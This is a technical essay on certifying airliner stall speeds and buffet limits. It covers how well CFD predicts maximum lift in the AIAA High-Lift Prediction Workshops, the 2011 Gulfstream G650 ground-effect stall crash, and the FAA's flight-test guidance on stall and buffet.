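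The United States adopted this definition in the FAA's *1-g Stall Speed as the Basis for Compliance With Part 25* (2002). Until then the reference was the lowest speed reached in the manoeuvre. That worked for early jets with fairly straight wings, whose noses dropped near the 1-g stall speed. A modern swept-wing aircraft can keep slowing down after its wings have stopped supporting its full weight, and how far it slows depends partly on the pilot's technique. For most airliners the 1-g speed was about 6 percent higher than the old reference, so the FAA cut the multipliers by about 6 percent to keep operating speeds roughly the same. The change also makes stall speed easier to compute, because it now depends mainly on maximum lift and much less on how the pilot flies the last few seconds.

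The flight test guide already allows limited use of analysis to predict maximum lift. For safety, pilots do stall tests well above the ground. Maximum lift usually increases as the Mach number falls, so a manufacturer would like to claim a higher value for lower altitudes. The FAA lets it extend the trend only up to the highest maximum lift coefficient that the aircraft has demonstrated. To go further, the manufacturer needs other test data, for example from a lighter variant with the same wing.

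Stall tests also show whether the warning comes early enough and whether an average pilot can recover easily, with the wings level and in a 30° bank, and with power on and off. A perfect prediction of maximum lift would not answer either question, or show what happens in a stall close to the runway, where the ground changes the flow.

### What a 5 percent error in lift does to a landing

At the 1-g stall speed, lift equals weight and the lift coefficient is at its maximum. Rearranging the definition of the lift coefficient gives

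V_stall = √(2W / (ρ S C_Lmax))

where ρ is the air density. Stall speed therefore varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift. Suppose CFD overpredicts maximum lift by 5 percent and gives a stall speed of 120 knots. The true stall speed is 120 × √1.05, or about 123 knots, which is 2.5 percent higher.

The landing approach speed must be at least 1.23 times the stall speed. The manufacturer would therefore publish an approach speed of 147.6 knots when the rule requires 151.2. A pilot flying at the published speed would be 20 percent above the stall speed instead of 23 percent. For take-off, the factor is 1.13 for the take-off safety speed of many jets and 1.18 for the final take-off speed.

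Three percentage points matter because turns use up much of the margin. At approach speed, the aircraft must be able to bank to 40° without setting off the stall warning. In a level turn at that angle, the wing has to lift 1.31 times the aircraft's weight, which raises the stall speed by 14 percent. If the warning begins 3 percent above the stall, it will sound at about 144.7 knots in this turn. The correct approach speed leaves a margin of 6.5 knots, and the published one leaves just under 3.

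Correcting the error makes the landing longer. An aircraft that touches down at its approach speed and brakes at a steady 2.5 metres per second squared needs about 1,153 metres to stop from 147.6 knots and about 1,211 metres from 151.2 knots. The increase is 5 percent because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The certified landing distance also includes the distance covered while descending from 50 feet, which grows by a smaller percentage, so the total would increase by between 2.5 and 5 percent.

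The operator could instead keep the lower speed and land about 5 percent lighter, which for a 65-tonne aircraft means leaving about three tonnes behind. In 2002 the FAA declined to raise operating speeds across the fleet because the gain in safety would not have justified the lost payload.

If CFD underpredicts maximum lift, the error is safe, but the aircraft must use more runway than necessary or carry less payload than it could. A manufacturer may therefore want a flight test even if the regulator would accept a cautious calculation.

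### The first two workshops: scatter near the stall

Since 2010, researchers have tested their codes on this problem in the High-Lift Prediction Workshops, which AIAA runs. Everyone computes the flow over the same openly available aircraft model, with its slats (surfaces that extend from the front of the wing) and flaps (at the back) deployed, and compares the results with wind tunnel measurements. Rumsey, in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, reviews the first four:

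| Workshop | Aircraft model measured | Participants | Data sets | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NASA trapezoidal wing | 21 | 39 | 4.3 million |
| 2013 | DLR-F11 | 26 | 48 | 1.35 and 15.1 million |
| 2017 | JAXA Standard Model | 35 | 79 | 1.93 million |
| 2022 | NASA High-Lift Common Research Model | 44 | 184 | 5.49 million |

Nearly all the entries in the first workshop used RANS. As a group they predicted too little lift, and they disagreed more as the wing approached the stall, with some predicting stall too early. Near the stall, a code that started from undisturbed air sometimes got stuck on a solution with far too much separation. Starting the same code from a finished solution at a lower angle sometimes avoided this. The predicted lift therefore depended on how the engineer ran the code as well as on its equations.

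The second workshop tested whether CFD could predict the effect of Reynolds number. The codes correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Their results again varied widely near maximum lift.

A manufacturer probably cannot compute a stall speed from the outline of a wing alone, because small parts can affect the stall a great deal. On the wind tunnel model, the brackets holding the slats disturbed the air and caused wedge-shaped patches of separation further back on the wing. Most entries that left the brackets out predicted that lift would keep rising well past the angle at which the real model stalled. The bundles of pressure tubes beside the brackets also seemed to have some effect.

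### 2017: the right lift for the wrong reasons

Some of the disagreement between codes came from their implementation rather than from physics. In the third workshop, participants ran a simple verification case, the wake behind a two-dimensional wing section, mostly with the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model. Only 6 of the 19 codes almost perfectly matched two reference codes in both drag and the lowest air speed at a chosen point in the wake. The other 13 were nominally solving the same equations, so they probably contained programming errors or nonstandard versions of the model.

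Three of the codes that passed went on to give more consistent results on a full aircraft shape than the Spalart–Allmaras entries as a whole, which suggested that better verification would remove part of the scatter. By 2022 all but two submissions were acceptably close to the expected answer on a new check, but the codes that had passed still disagreed widely on the complete aircraft. Rumsey reports an unconfirmed suspicion that all their meshes were much too coarse.

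A more serious problem was that several RANS entries came close to the measured lift near the maximum but predicted separation in the wrong places. The organisers found this by comparing the computations with pressure measurements and pictures of the surface flow. They typically had too much separation on the outer wing, behind the slat brackets, and too little near the wing root, and the two errors partly cancelled in the total lift.

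Suppose, for example, that separation on the real wing reduces the lift coefficient by 0.20, all of it near the root. A RANS code predicts a loss of 0.05 near the root and 0.15 on the outer wing. The total loss is 0.20 in both cases, so the predicted lift is exactly right.

The agreement would be of little use to a manufacturer. The outer part of a swept wing is further back, so losing lift there tends to push the nose up, which makes a stall worse. The ailerons, which control roll, are usually there too. The code would therefore mispredict how the aircraft behaves in a stall, even though it got the stall speed right. Its stall speed predictions would also be unreliable for the next design. If engineers changed the brackets in a way that removed all outboard separation, the code would predict a gain of 0.15 in lift coefficient that the real wing would not show.

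Validation against total lift alone can't detect this kind of error; it also takes measurements of where the lift comes from. After 2017 the organisers began routinely collecting computed surface flow patterns from participants. One 2017 entry did match the measured separation better, using a lattice Boltzmann method. Like large-eddy simulation, this method computes the larger eddies directly.

### 2022: methods that compute the eddies

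For the fourth workshop, the organisers grouped participants by method and had them meet regularly for a year beforehand. Previously, people had worked alone and seen everyone else's results only at the workshop. The new aircraft model was the high-lift version of the Common Research Model, which has been the workshops' main subject ever since.

RANS was again unreliable near maximum lift, and the few RANS entries with reasonable totals again had the wrong separation pattern. WMLES and the hybrid methods generally gave the most accurate forces, and their surface flow on the outer wing looked much more like the pattern oil traced on the wind-tunnel model. Rumsey concludes that these methods can predict the flow near maximum lift more accurately, and for the right reasons.

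Five entries simulated the wind tunnel, including its walls, and all five matched the uncorrected lift measurements very well. But one of them, which used RANS, still predicted too much flow separation behind the engine. An excellent match in total lift, even with the tunnel's influence accounted for, was therefore weak evidence that a method had modelled the stall correctly.

Surprisingly, the newer methods as a group were less accurate than RANS at low angles of attack, where most of the flow stays attached and RANS usually does well.

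### 2024: adding one part at a time

The fifth workshop, in August 2024, tried to find out which parts of the aircraft make maximum lift hard to predict. ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, supplied wind tunnel data for a model with slats only, then with flaps added, then with engine nacelles added. Twelve teams took part in the WMLES group alone (Kiris, 2024, *WMLES Technology Focus Group Summary*).

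The AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024) measures the scatter in predicted lift coefficient as 2√3 times the standard deviation. This would be the width of the range if the predictions were spread evenly across it.

| Configuration | RANS, low angle | Hybrid, low angle | WMLES, low angle | RANS, near maximum lift | Hybrid, near maximum lift | WMLES, near maximum lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
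| Slats | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Slats and flaps | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Slats, flaps and nacelles | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The complete model's maximum lift coefficient is roughly 2.6. For an aircraft that stalls at about 120 knots, a spread of 0.47 in that coefficient means stall speeds about 11 knots apart, and a spread of 0.19 means about 4.5 knots. The newer methods were therefore a large improvement, but a manufacturer picking one of these WMLES codes at random could still get a stall speed a couple of knots from the middle of the group. All the codes could also be wrong in the same direction, so close agreement between them doesn't show that they are accurate.

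In the low-angle columns, WMLES results agreed to within 0.02 with only slats fitted. Adding flaps increased the scatter about sevenfold because the codes gave different predictions of whether the air over the flaps separates. About half of the WMLES participants predicted much less separation over the flaps than was measured. On the complete aircraft, WMLES scatter was nearly as large at low angles as near maximum lift. The AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop committee could not say that agreement with measurements on the full configuration had improved since 2022, and noted that scatter near maximum lift had persisted over the years.

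A bare wing and fuselage, without slats or flaps, was one of the harder cases. At an angle of attack of 11°, verified RANS codes using the same turbulence model and good meshes agreed on lift to within 0.004. The WMLES results varied by about 0.1 and tended towards two values, near 1.02 and 1.08. The committee would expect two wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01. The planned measurements had not arrived, so nobody could tell whether the lift the RANS codes agreed on was correct.

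### A setting that changes the stall

Much of the trouble with WMLES comes from the front edges of the slats and wing, where the boundary layer is often laminar (smooth and orderly) before it becomes turbulent further back. The usual wall model assumes that it is turbulent everywhere. Turbulent air causes more friction on the surface, so the simulated boundary layer loses too much momentum at the front and may separate too early. In 2024, many teams found that this made their predicted maximum lift too low.

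*LAVA WMLES Results for the 5th High-Lift Prediction Workshop*, by Sozer, Barad and colleagues, describes a simple remedy from NASA's Ames Research Center. Their code measures how strongly the computed flow near the surface fluctuates and divides this by the friction. It uses the turbulent wall model where the ratio is above a threshold and treats the flow next to the surface as laminar elsewhere.

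Without the sensor, the air separated from the slat and maximum lift was well below the measured value. With the sensor, the flow stayed attached, as it had in the tunnel, and the lift curve matched the measurements almost perfectly, including the stall angle. The separation wedges on the outer wing also matched, which is much better evidence for the simulation than a match in total lift alone. The simulation differed slightly from the experiment near the wing root, where it had a patch of separation that the oil pictures did not show.

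But the threshold is a weak point. Earlier researchers had suggested 0.25, and the Ames team settled on 0.05 after experimenting with their own code. Near maximum lift, the predicted lift was very sensitive to the threshold and rose as it increased from zero to 0.075. The predicted pitching moment (the tendency of the nose to rise or fall) was closest to the measurement with the sensor off and furthest from it at 0.05. The team suspects that its mesh was too coarse where the wing's wake meets the tail, and was still investigating.

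Sozer and colleagues think that the same threshold may work for other aircraft. They may be right, but a good match on the shape used to choose the threshold can't establish that. The committee similarly found that these sensors in general moved results sharply towards the measurements but might not be truly predictive. One other simulation, on a very fine mesh, appeared to be converging on a lower maximum lift, so adding cells may not remove the need for such a model.

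### What these simulations cost

The Ames team's best mesh for the complete aircraft had 325 million cells. Simulating one convective unit, the time the oncoming air takes to travel the wing's average chord, took about an hour on 64 graphics processors or 1.6 hours on 200 conventional processors. The run near maximum lift lasted about 70 units, so a single angle of attack took roughly three days on the graphics processors. Running all seven angles in the workshop case one after another would take around three weeks.

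Those 70 units cover only about seven seconds of flight for the full-size aircraft. In a real stall test, a pilot who starts 20 percent above a stall speed of 120 knots and slows by one knot per second takes 24 seconds to reach the stall. The simulations also hold the aircraft at a fixed angle, whereas in a real test the speed falls and the angle changes throughout.

*WMLES for the Fifth High-Lift Prediction Workshop Cases Using FUN3D*, by Wang, Rumsey and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, reports 128 WMLES solutions from another code. The meshes had up to 20 billion points, but about 500 million were enough to predict maximum lift reasonably accurately at the Reynolds numbers of most wind tunnel tests. A certification programme would need such simulations for every flap setting and for enough weights and altitudes to cover the aircraft's use. That is a lot of computing, but it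 is no longer unreasonable for a large manufacturer, and accuracy on a new design is now the harder problem.

### NASA's 5 percent target

NASA's challenge to match flight-test measurements of maximum lift was limited to methods that compute turbulent eddies with a practical amount of computing. Coleman and colleagues describe its working target as predicting the maximum lift coefficient to within 5 percent.

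NASA's target of 5 percent error in maximum lift looks loose compared with the stall rules. A 5 percent error in lift gives a 2.5 percent error in stall speed, or 3 knots at 120 knots. The reference stall speed must be at least 2 percent (or 2 knots, if that is greater) above the speed at which a stick pusher operates, and the permitted error is larger than this margin. The FAA's flight test guide treats the effect of idle thrust on stall speed as insignificant only if it is half a knot or less. Predicting stall speed to within half a knot at 120 knots would require lift to be accurate to about 0.8 percent. Half a knot is a threshold for ignoring one small effect, not a measure of flight-test accuracy, and flight tests have scatter of their own. Still, a method could meet NASA's target and fall well short of the certification rule's requirement that it be "equal in accuracy" to a flight test.

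Delegates at NASA's May 2025 workshop agreed that the challenge was not finished, despite progress with WMLES. A separate review panel's evaluation of the work is not public. For certification, the most important gap is a true prediction for an unfamiliar high-lift shape.

The workshops had not filled that gap because their results were not really blind. In a blind test, participants commit to an answer before they can see the measurements. For the fifth workshop, ONERA had provided the data for two of the configurations in October 2023, ten months before the meeting, and the groups shared their findings with each other during that time. This was a good way to learn, and Coleman and colleagues credit the groups with greatly accelerating progress. But if twelve teams can see the measurements and adjust their meshes and settings together, a close match shows only that WMLES can reproduce the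 flow, not how close the teams would have come without seeing the data.

The delegates had other reservations, several of which bear on how far success with one aircraft model would carry over to another:

- WMLES often did worse than RANS at low angles of attack, so a manufacturer might need one method for most of the lift curve and another for the top.
- WMLES codes differ so much in their details that nobody can yet verify them against a common answer, as RANS codes can.
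- Getting good results still took expert knowledge, particularly in building the mesh.
- At low speed, pressure dominates the flow over the Common Research Model, which makes it easier to predict than flows where friction matters more. Even a smooth bump in a wind tunnel can be harder.
- Most comparisons still used total forces. Delegates wanted measurements of the air's speed and turbulence away from the surface.

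The last point goes back to the lesson of 2017. At the time of Rumsey's review, the most recent workshop model with published velocity measurements was the DLR-F11 from 2013, and that year's CFD had matched the measurements poorly.

Some delegates expected the laminar region to matter less in flight than in a wind tunnel, because the boundary layer becomes turbulent sooner at full-scale Reynolds numbers. This is consistent with the Ames simulations, in which the laminar regions shrank slightly as the Reynolds number rose from 5.5 to 16 million. But surface roughness and ice complicate predictions for operational wings. The delegates considered the effects of roughness very uncertain, and ice reduces maximum lift.

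WMLES has already helped manufacturers answer specific questions about problems seen in flight, where engineers know what happened but not why. The delegates did not yet consider it ready as a general design tool, let alone as a basis for certification.

### Results from 2026

The closest thing to a blind test so far is in *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), which presents a large set of WMLES results for training machine learning models. It includes ONERA's complete landing configuration as what it calls a blind validation test. This case went through the same semi-automated process as the others, in which a first, coarse solution guides the mesh refinement. On the refined mesh, lift, drag and pitching moment agreed reasonably well with experiment, and the simulation reproduced the wedge-shaped separation on the outer wing near the stall.

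This is progress on one of the 2025 complaints, because a largely automatic process leaves an expert less room to steer the mesh towards the known answer. The main gap remains, because the aircraft was the one used in the fifth workshop, its measurements were already public, and the Reynolds number was only 1.6 million, compared with 5.9 million in the workshop and around 30 million at full scale.

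Other recent work suggests that success still depends heavily on the details of the method. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) tested a machine-learned wall model and a conventional one on the workshop's slat-and-flap configuration. Both deviated significantly from the reference data near and beyond stall.

Balakumar and Iyer (2026), in *On Capturing Laminar/Turbulent Regions Over a Wing Using WMLES*, show why the front of the wing is difficult to simulate. They simulated a simple symmetrical wing section at zero angle of attack, far from stall. A mesh that suited the turbulent region had too few points to capture the thin laminar layer. Refining the mesh near the surface corrected the laminar region but made the turbulent region inaccurate. They got both right only after fitting the mesh to the boundary layer's thickness, which they took from an earlier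 RANS computation, and adding small artificial disturbances to trigger turbulence.

In their results, fluctuations appeared about 60 percent of the way along the chord without artificial disturbances, but began growing at about 10 percent with them. A simulation contains much less background noise than real air, so a sensor like the one at Ames, which waits for fluctuations, may switch to turbulent flow much too far back. On a slat near the stall, that could make the predicted lift too high.

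The fifth workshop's submissions may allow a better test. Participants also computed the Common Research Model at Reynolds numbers up to 30 million, and NASA had not released the matching wind tunnel data when they submitted their results. *HLPW5 Group Discussion* (AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop, 2024) records that the organisers accepted corrections until 20 September 2024 but no new data sets. Comparing those submissions with the measurements would be close to a blind test of the Reynolds number effect, although on a familiar shape.

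A sixth workshop is also in preparation. *RANS Technical Focus Group (TFG)* (Diskin and Park, 2026), presented in January 2026, sets out plans for its RANS group. *Fidelity Pointwise Grid Generation Efforts* (Djeddi, Malone and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test case as a simplified wing with a full-length slat and a shorter flap, in open air at a Reynolds number of 3.55 million. The simpler shape should help show whether the codes can give similar results. To test whether the codes can predict a stall, the organisers would have to measure an unfamiliar aircraft and withhold the data until every team had submitted its answer.

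## The 2011 Gulfstream G650 crash and stall near the ground

Pilots do stall tests at a safe height, but some take-off tests bring an aircraft close to a stall within a few feet of the runway. On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during one of these tests at Roswell, New Mexico, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers. Gulfstream had overestimated by almost 2° the angle of attack at which the wing would stall near the ground. But more analysis beforehand could have shown that the test's target speeds were unachievable, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

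### The twelfth take-off

Gulfstream was measuring take-off performance for the G650's type certificate and flight manual. It chose Roswell, at an elevation of 3,671 feet, so that it could extrapolate the results to airports at almost 10,000 feet without more testing.

On the accident flight, the crew simulated an engine failure by pulling the right engine back to idle at about 105 knots, then continued the take-off. The pilot was to raise the nose to a pitch angle of 9° at 127 knots. The aircraft should have reached its take-off safety speed, V2, by a height of 35 feet. V2 must be at least 1.13 times the stall speed, and Gulfstream had chosen that minimum, which was 135 knots for this run. A higher V2 needs a longer runway, and the company had guaranteed a take-off distance of 6,000 feet at the usual flap setting.

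On each of the first eleven take-offs that morning, the aircraft exceeded its target speed at 35 feet by 4 to 12 knots. The team tried to correct this by having the pilot raise the nose further and sooner, which turns speed into height. On the twelfth take-off, the pilot raised the nose past 9° without pausing.

The outer part of the right wing stalled at an angle of attack of 11.2°, a fifth of a second after the right wheels left the runway. The aircraft rolled right, and the pilot could not stop the roll with the control wheel and rudder. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, came on 1.7 seconds after the stall began, because Gulfstream had set it to activate at 12.3°. The right wingtip then hit the runway. The aircraft veered off, struck a concrete structure that ruptured a fuel tank, and burned. The NTSB judged that the four people on board could have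 survived the impact, but smoke and fire killed them.

### Why a wing stalls earlier near the ground

Ground effect is the change in airflow around a wing when it is close to the ground. A panel of manufacturers, regulators, airlines and a pilots' union explains the mechanism in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017). A lifting wing normally pushes air down behind it and sheds a vortex from each tip. The ground suppresses both and can also partly block the air passing under the wing. Some of that air then flows over the wing instead, which lowers the pressure at the front of the upper surface.

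At low angles of attack, the wing therefore produces more lift than it would in free air. But the pressure on the upper surface starts lower and rises more steeply towards the back of the wing, so the boundary layer separates and the wing stalls at a smaller angle.

Ground effect is generally negligible above one wingspan, about 100 feet for the G650, and large when the gap under the wing is 5 to 10 percent of the span, or roughly 5 to 10 feet. A pilot who raises the nose quickly at lift-off reaches the highest angle of attack close to the ground, where the wing stalls at the lowest angle.

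### How Gulfstream estimated the stall angle

Gulfstream put the free-air stall angle for the accident flight at 14.7°. It had originally subtracted 2° for ground effect, based on low-speed wind tunnel tests of the G650, and had used the same figure on earlier aircraft. One of its aerodynamicists told investigators that flight tests could not refine the figure, because everyone expected the aircraft to stay below its stall angle near the ground.

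In March 2011, the engineer leading the tests reduced the allowance to 1.6°, which gave a stall angle of 13.1°. He replaced a wind tunnel figure with one based on flight measurements of the lowest speeds at which the G650 could leave the ground. The NTSB found that he had apparently assumed that the maximum lift coefficient was the same near the ground as in free air.

An example with invented figures shows how much the stall angle near the ground depends on that assumption. Suppose a wing stalls in free air at 14.7° with a lift coefficient of 1.80, and the coefficient rises by 0.1 per degree (ignoring the bend in the curve near the peak). Near the ground, the wing's lift coefficient is 0.16 higher at every angle. If its maximum is still 1.80, the wing stalls at 13.1°. If the ground lowers the maximum to 1.64, it stalls at 11.5°. The 9 percent loss of maximum lift doubles the reduction in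 stall angle, from 1.6° to 3.2°.

The engineer's assumption had some support in the technical literature, although publications disagreed about it. A peer-reviewed 2007 paper by an engineer at another manufacturer stated that maximum lift near the ground was similar to maximum lift away from it.

Investigators used the flight recordings to find the angle of attack at which the wing actually stalled. Gulfstream computed the expected forces and moments on the aircraft with an engineering simulator, then compared them with those needed to produce the recorded motion. As the angle of attack passed 11.2°, the aircraft experienced a large rolling and yawing moment to the right that the simulator did not predict, which indicated that the air had separated from the outer right wing.

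Gulfstream also ran CFD after the accident and found that the ground lowered the stall angle by as much as 3.25° at the accident flap setting, about twice the company's allowance and close to the 3.5° difference seen on the accident flight. The people running the CFD already had the flight data, so this was not a blind test.

### Two earlier wing drops

The G650 had already stalled twice near the ground in the same test programme, and each time it rolled 8° to the right just after lift-off. The NTSB and Gulfstream worked out the stall angles for both events after the crash:

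| Flight | Free-air stall angle | Predicted stall angle near the ground | Actual stall angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (16 November 2010) | 14.2° | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| 132 (14 March 2011) | 14.2° | 12.2° | 11.0° |
| 153 (2 April 2011, the accident) | 14.7° | 13.1° | 11.2° |

On flight 88, the pilot raised the nose 3° beyond the target. The team attributed the aircraft's roll to this and immediately repeated the test. A later company briefing included the highest angle of attack reached, 11.5°, but nobody there considered whether the wing had stalled below the predicted angle.

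The pilots of flight 132 suspected a stall while they were still in the cockpit. The lead engineer and a senior test pilot then looked at the data, which showed that the angle of attack had reached 11.5°. The engineer understood that the wing would not stall near the ground until at least 13°, so they ruled out a stall. They concluded that the aircraft had slipped sideways, and that the roll was worse because the yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, was switched off. But the roll was evidence that the predicted stall angle was wrong.

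The NTSB found that Gulfstream could have worked out the true reduction in stall angle before the accident from data on earlier take-offs, particularly these two. Gulfstream had analysed similar events thoroughly on two earlier aircraft. After a wingtip struck the runway on one of them, the GIV, the company found that the wing had stalled 2° below its free-air angle. For the G650, it had no procedure requiring senior engineers to review an unexpected result before testing continued. The company was trying to certify the aircraft by September 2011, and the NTSB thought that pressure to keep to the schedule had probably contributed to the superficial reviews.

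The stick shaker, which warns pilots of a stall, had been interrupting tests. In March 2011, Gulfstream engineers raised its setting from the equivalent of an 11.6° angle of attack to 12.3°, which cut the expected margin between the warning and the stall from 1.5° to 0.8°. On the accident flight, the wing stalled at an angle below even the old setting.

The lead engineer lowered the target pitch for the flap setting used in the accident from 10° to 9°, partly to stay clear of the angles reached in the two wing drops. He also told the crew to abandon a take-off if the pitch reached 11° early on, but the test cards did not include this limit and nobody on the ground was assigned to watch for it. At the lower target pitch, the aircraft needed about 4 more knots to lift off, but nobody raised the target speeds to match.

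### Speeds that simulation could have ruled out

Gulfstream also relied on experience with other aircraft to set the G650's target speeds. On the GIV, the speeds at which the aircraft could leave the ground had led to a V2 slightly below the legal minimum, so the company had started from the minimum V2 and worked backwards to the speeds for lift-off and for raising the nose. It assumed the same method would suit the G650, although the legal definition of the minimum V2 had since changed. It took the differences between the speeds from the G550.

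Data from the eleventh take-off show why the method failed. The aircraft left the ground at 135 knots, with a target V2 of 136, and reached 35 feet about 8.5 seconds later at 145 knots. At that average acceleration, it would have passed its target within a second of lift-off, more than seven seconds before it reached 35 feet. The pilot could have held the speed down only by pulling the nose up sharply close to the runway, which Gulfstream's principal performance engineer later called "an almost impossible task".

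Gulfstream had not checked the speeds with a simulation or any other calculation of the aircraft's motion during take-off. The principal engineer gave the work needed to develop such a program as the reason. The company also had a ground simulator, but a test pilot said it was too unrealistic to validate the speeds. The NTSB disagreed and concluded that either kind of analysis would probably have shown, before the tests began, that the aircraft could not achieve the target speeds.

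That judgement was made with hindsight, but later events support it. After the accident, Gulfstream developed new take-off speeds with a desktop computer simulation. For the conditions of the accident flight, V2 rose from 135 to 150 knots, or from about 1.13 to 1.26 times the stall speed. Pilots practised the new take-off technique in the simulator before flying it. At the test site, engineers compared each flight with simulations and agreed to stop if the aircraft behaved differently. The company had successfully repeated its tests by March 2012, and the FAA certified the G650 that September.

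The stall angle near the ground was difficult to predict because it depends on where the air separates from the wing. The speed at 35 feet depends mainly on thrust, drag, weight and how quickly the pilot raises the nose, so it is much easier to predict. A fairly rough model of the speed would have been enough to find the 15-knot error, and would have protected the crew even without a correct stall angle. The NTSB notes that a manufacturer can do these tests safely without knowing exactly how much the ground lowers the stall angle, as long as it has worked out the speeds properly.

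The accident is therefore a strong argument against relying on an estimate in conditions where nobody has validated it, and an equally strong one for doing more analysis before a dangerous test, even when the analysis is too crude to replace the test.

### The FAA's guidance on stall in ground effect

The FAA revised its flight test guide, AC 25-7D, in Change 1, dated 16 September 2025. The FAA says the revision adds or updates guidance on stall in ground effect in response to NTSB recommendations. The advisory committee's panel had agreed on a proposed text in December 2016. The FAA was free to alter it, but the proposal shows what manufacturers and regulators thought test teams should do.

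The proposal leaves the certification rules unchanged. It recommends that manufacturers include stall in ground effect in their hazard assessment before take-off tests, set margins below the expected stall angle, and maintain those margins during testing. Test pilots should know how the aircraft stalls in free air and have a recovery technique ready. The proposal also says that a stall warning may come on too late if the system's designers did not allow for ground effect, and that V2 may have to be higher than the legal minimum to keep the aircraft safely below its stall angle during take-off.

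The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee considers 4° to 5° a reasonable estimate of how much the ground lowers the stall angle with take-off flaps, if a manufacturer has no better data for its own aircraft. For the G650's accident flight, this estimate would have given a stall angle of 9.7° to 10.7°, below the actual 11.2°. The committee cautions that the reduction may be larger for some designs.

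The proposal urges "extreme caution" with wind tunnel results obtained at Reynolds numbers below those of flight, because they may miss the effect of the ground on the stall. It describes CFD as useful but difficult to apply to this problem. Before using either method to predict a stall near the ground, a manufacturer should check it against stalls flown in free air. This tests the method on the right aircraft at full scale but doesn't validate its prediction of the ground's effect, so the proposal also recommends conservative margins. The committee expects some risk to remain for smaller companies that modify existing aircraft, since they may not be able to afford high-quality CFD or wind tunnel tests.

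## Buffet: flight-tested on new types, analysed for added radomes

At cruising height, shock waves can make air separate from a wing at an angle of attack of only a few degrees, much less than it takes to stall the wing near the ground. This separation usually causes buffet. Pilots test every new airliner type for buffet at speeds that no airline flight should reach. But a company that adds a radome to an already certified aircraft may be able to replace the fastest of those flights with CFD.

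### From a shock wave to a shaking cabin

Airliners cruise at roughly Mach 0.80 to 0.85, or 80 to 85 percent of the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over the wing, so above part of the upper surface it moves faster than sound even though the aircraft does not. Further back it has to slow down again, and it usually does this abruptly, at a shock wave standing on the wing. If the shock is at right angles to the flow, the pressure rises across it by the ratio

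p₂ / p₁ = 1 + (7/6)(M² − 1)

where M is the Mach number of the air just ahead of the shock. At Mach 1.1 the pressure rises by about 25 percent, at Mach 1.3 by about 80 percent, and at Mach 1.4 it more than doubles.

The slow air in the boundary layer must cross this pressure rise in a very short distance. A weak shock only thickens the layer. As a rough rule, a turbulent boundary layer separates once the air ahead of the shock reaches about Mach 1.3. At first the flow reattaches a little further back, leaving a small bubble of reversed flow under the shock. If the pilot flies faster or raises the nose, the shock gets stronger and the bubble grows until it reaches the trailing edge.

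At that stage the shock may begin to move. The separated air changes the effective shape of the rear of the wing, which reduces lift and pushes the shock forward. In the simplest account, the air has accelerated less at this forward position, so the shock is weaker, the boundary layer reattaches, and the shock moves back to where it was strong. The cycle then repeats. Researchers still disagree about what sustains it. Some attribute it to pressure waves travelling forward from the trailing edge, while others treat it as an instability of the whole flow that appears above a critical angle.

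ONERA ran the best-known experiment on this cycle, using an OAT15A wing section with a 23-centimetre chord. At Mach 0.73, the flow was steady up to an angle of attack of about 3°. At 3.5°, the shock moved back and forth about 69 times a second. The frequency is proportional to the airspeed divided by the chord, so on a seven-metre chord at a similar airspeed, the cycle would repeat about 2.3 times a second. On swept wings, patches of separated flow also travel along the span, and most of the unsteadiness is at several times that frequency.

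These frequencies are in the range where a large wing naturally bends and twists. The changing pressures shake the wing, which shakes the fuselage and the people in it. Separated air can also flow back over the tail and shake it directly. A radome on top of the fuselage can cause buffet too, because air speeds up over any bump. If the air goes fast enough, a shock forms on the radome, and the disturbed air behind the shock may reach the fin.

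### What pilots have to show on a new type

The US rule on buffet is section 25.251 of part 25, and the European rule, CS 25.251, is nearly the same. Under paragraph (b), each part of the aircraft must be "demonstrated in flight" to be free from excessive vibration at speeds up to V_DF/M_DF, the demonstrated dive speed. (V_DF is an airspeed, which is the limit at lower altitudes, and M_DF is a Mach number, which is the limit higher up.) This wording specifies the method as well as the standard, so a manufacturer can't simply substitute a calculation, however accurate.

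In June 2026, the FAA issued Change 2, a draft revision of its flight test guide that deals mainly with buffet. In the draft, the FAA treats vibration as excessive if it may damage the structure, immediately or through fatigue, tires or annoys the pilots enough to interfere with their work, or makes the instruments hard to read.

The dive speed is well above V_MO/M_MO, the maximum speed at which airlines may operate the aircraft, because a gust or a mistake may put the nose down and the aircraft will gain speed before the crew recovers. In one test of this, the pilot lowers the nose to between 6° and 12° below the horizon, lets the aircraft accelerate until three seconds after it passes V_MO/M_MO, and pulls out at no more than 1.5 g. The dive Mach number is normally at least 0.07 above M_MO, although the FAA may accept a margin of as little as 0.05 if the manufacturer justifies it by analysis.

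For a new type, the crew starts from steady flight at V_MO/M_MO and accelerates to the dive speed. They repeat this at several altitudes, from the highest practicable cruising altitude down to the lowest, with the aircraft as heavy as practicable and its centre of gravity at or near the forward limit. They also fly at the dive speed with the speed brakes extended. The FAA wants the structural tests and calculations for a given speed finished before anyone flies at that speed.

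Paragraph (d) is stricter about buffet but covers a smaller range of speeds. There must be no perceptible buffet in straight flight in the cruise configuration at any speed up to V_MO/M_MO, except buffet that warns of a stall. If the crew can feel any other buffet, the manufacturer may have to limit the aircraft's weight or altitude.

Under paragraph (e), the manufacturer must determine how hard the aircraft can manoeuvre before buffet begins. This applies to any aircraft with a design dive speed above Mach 0.6 or a maximum altitude above 25,000 feet, which includes practically every jet airliner. The flight manual gives the results as a boundary in terms of speed, weight, altitude and load factor.

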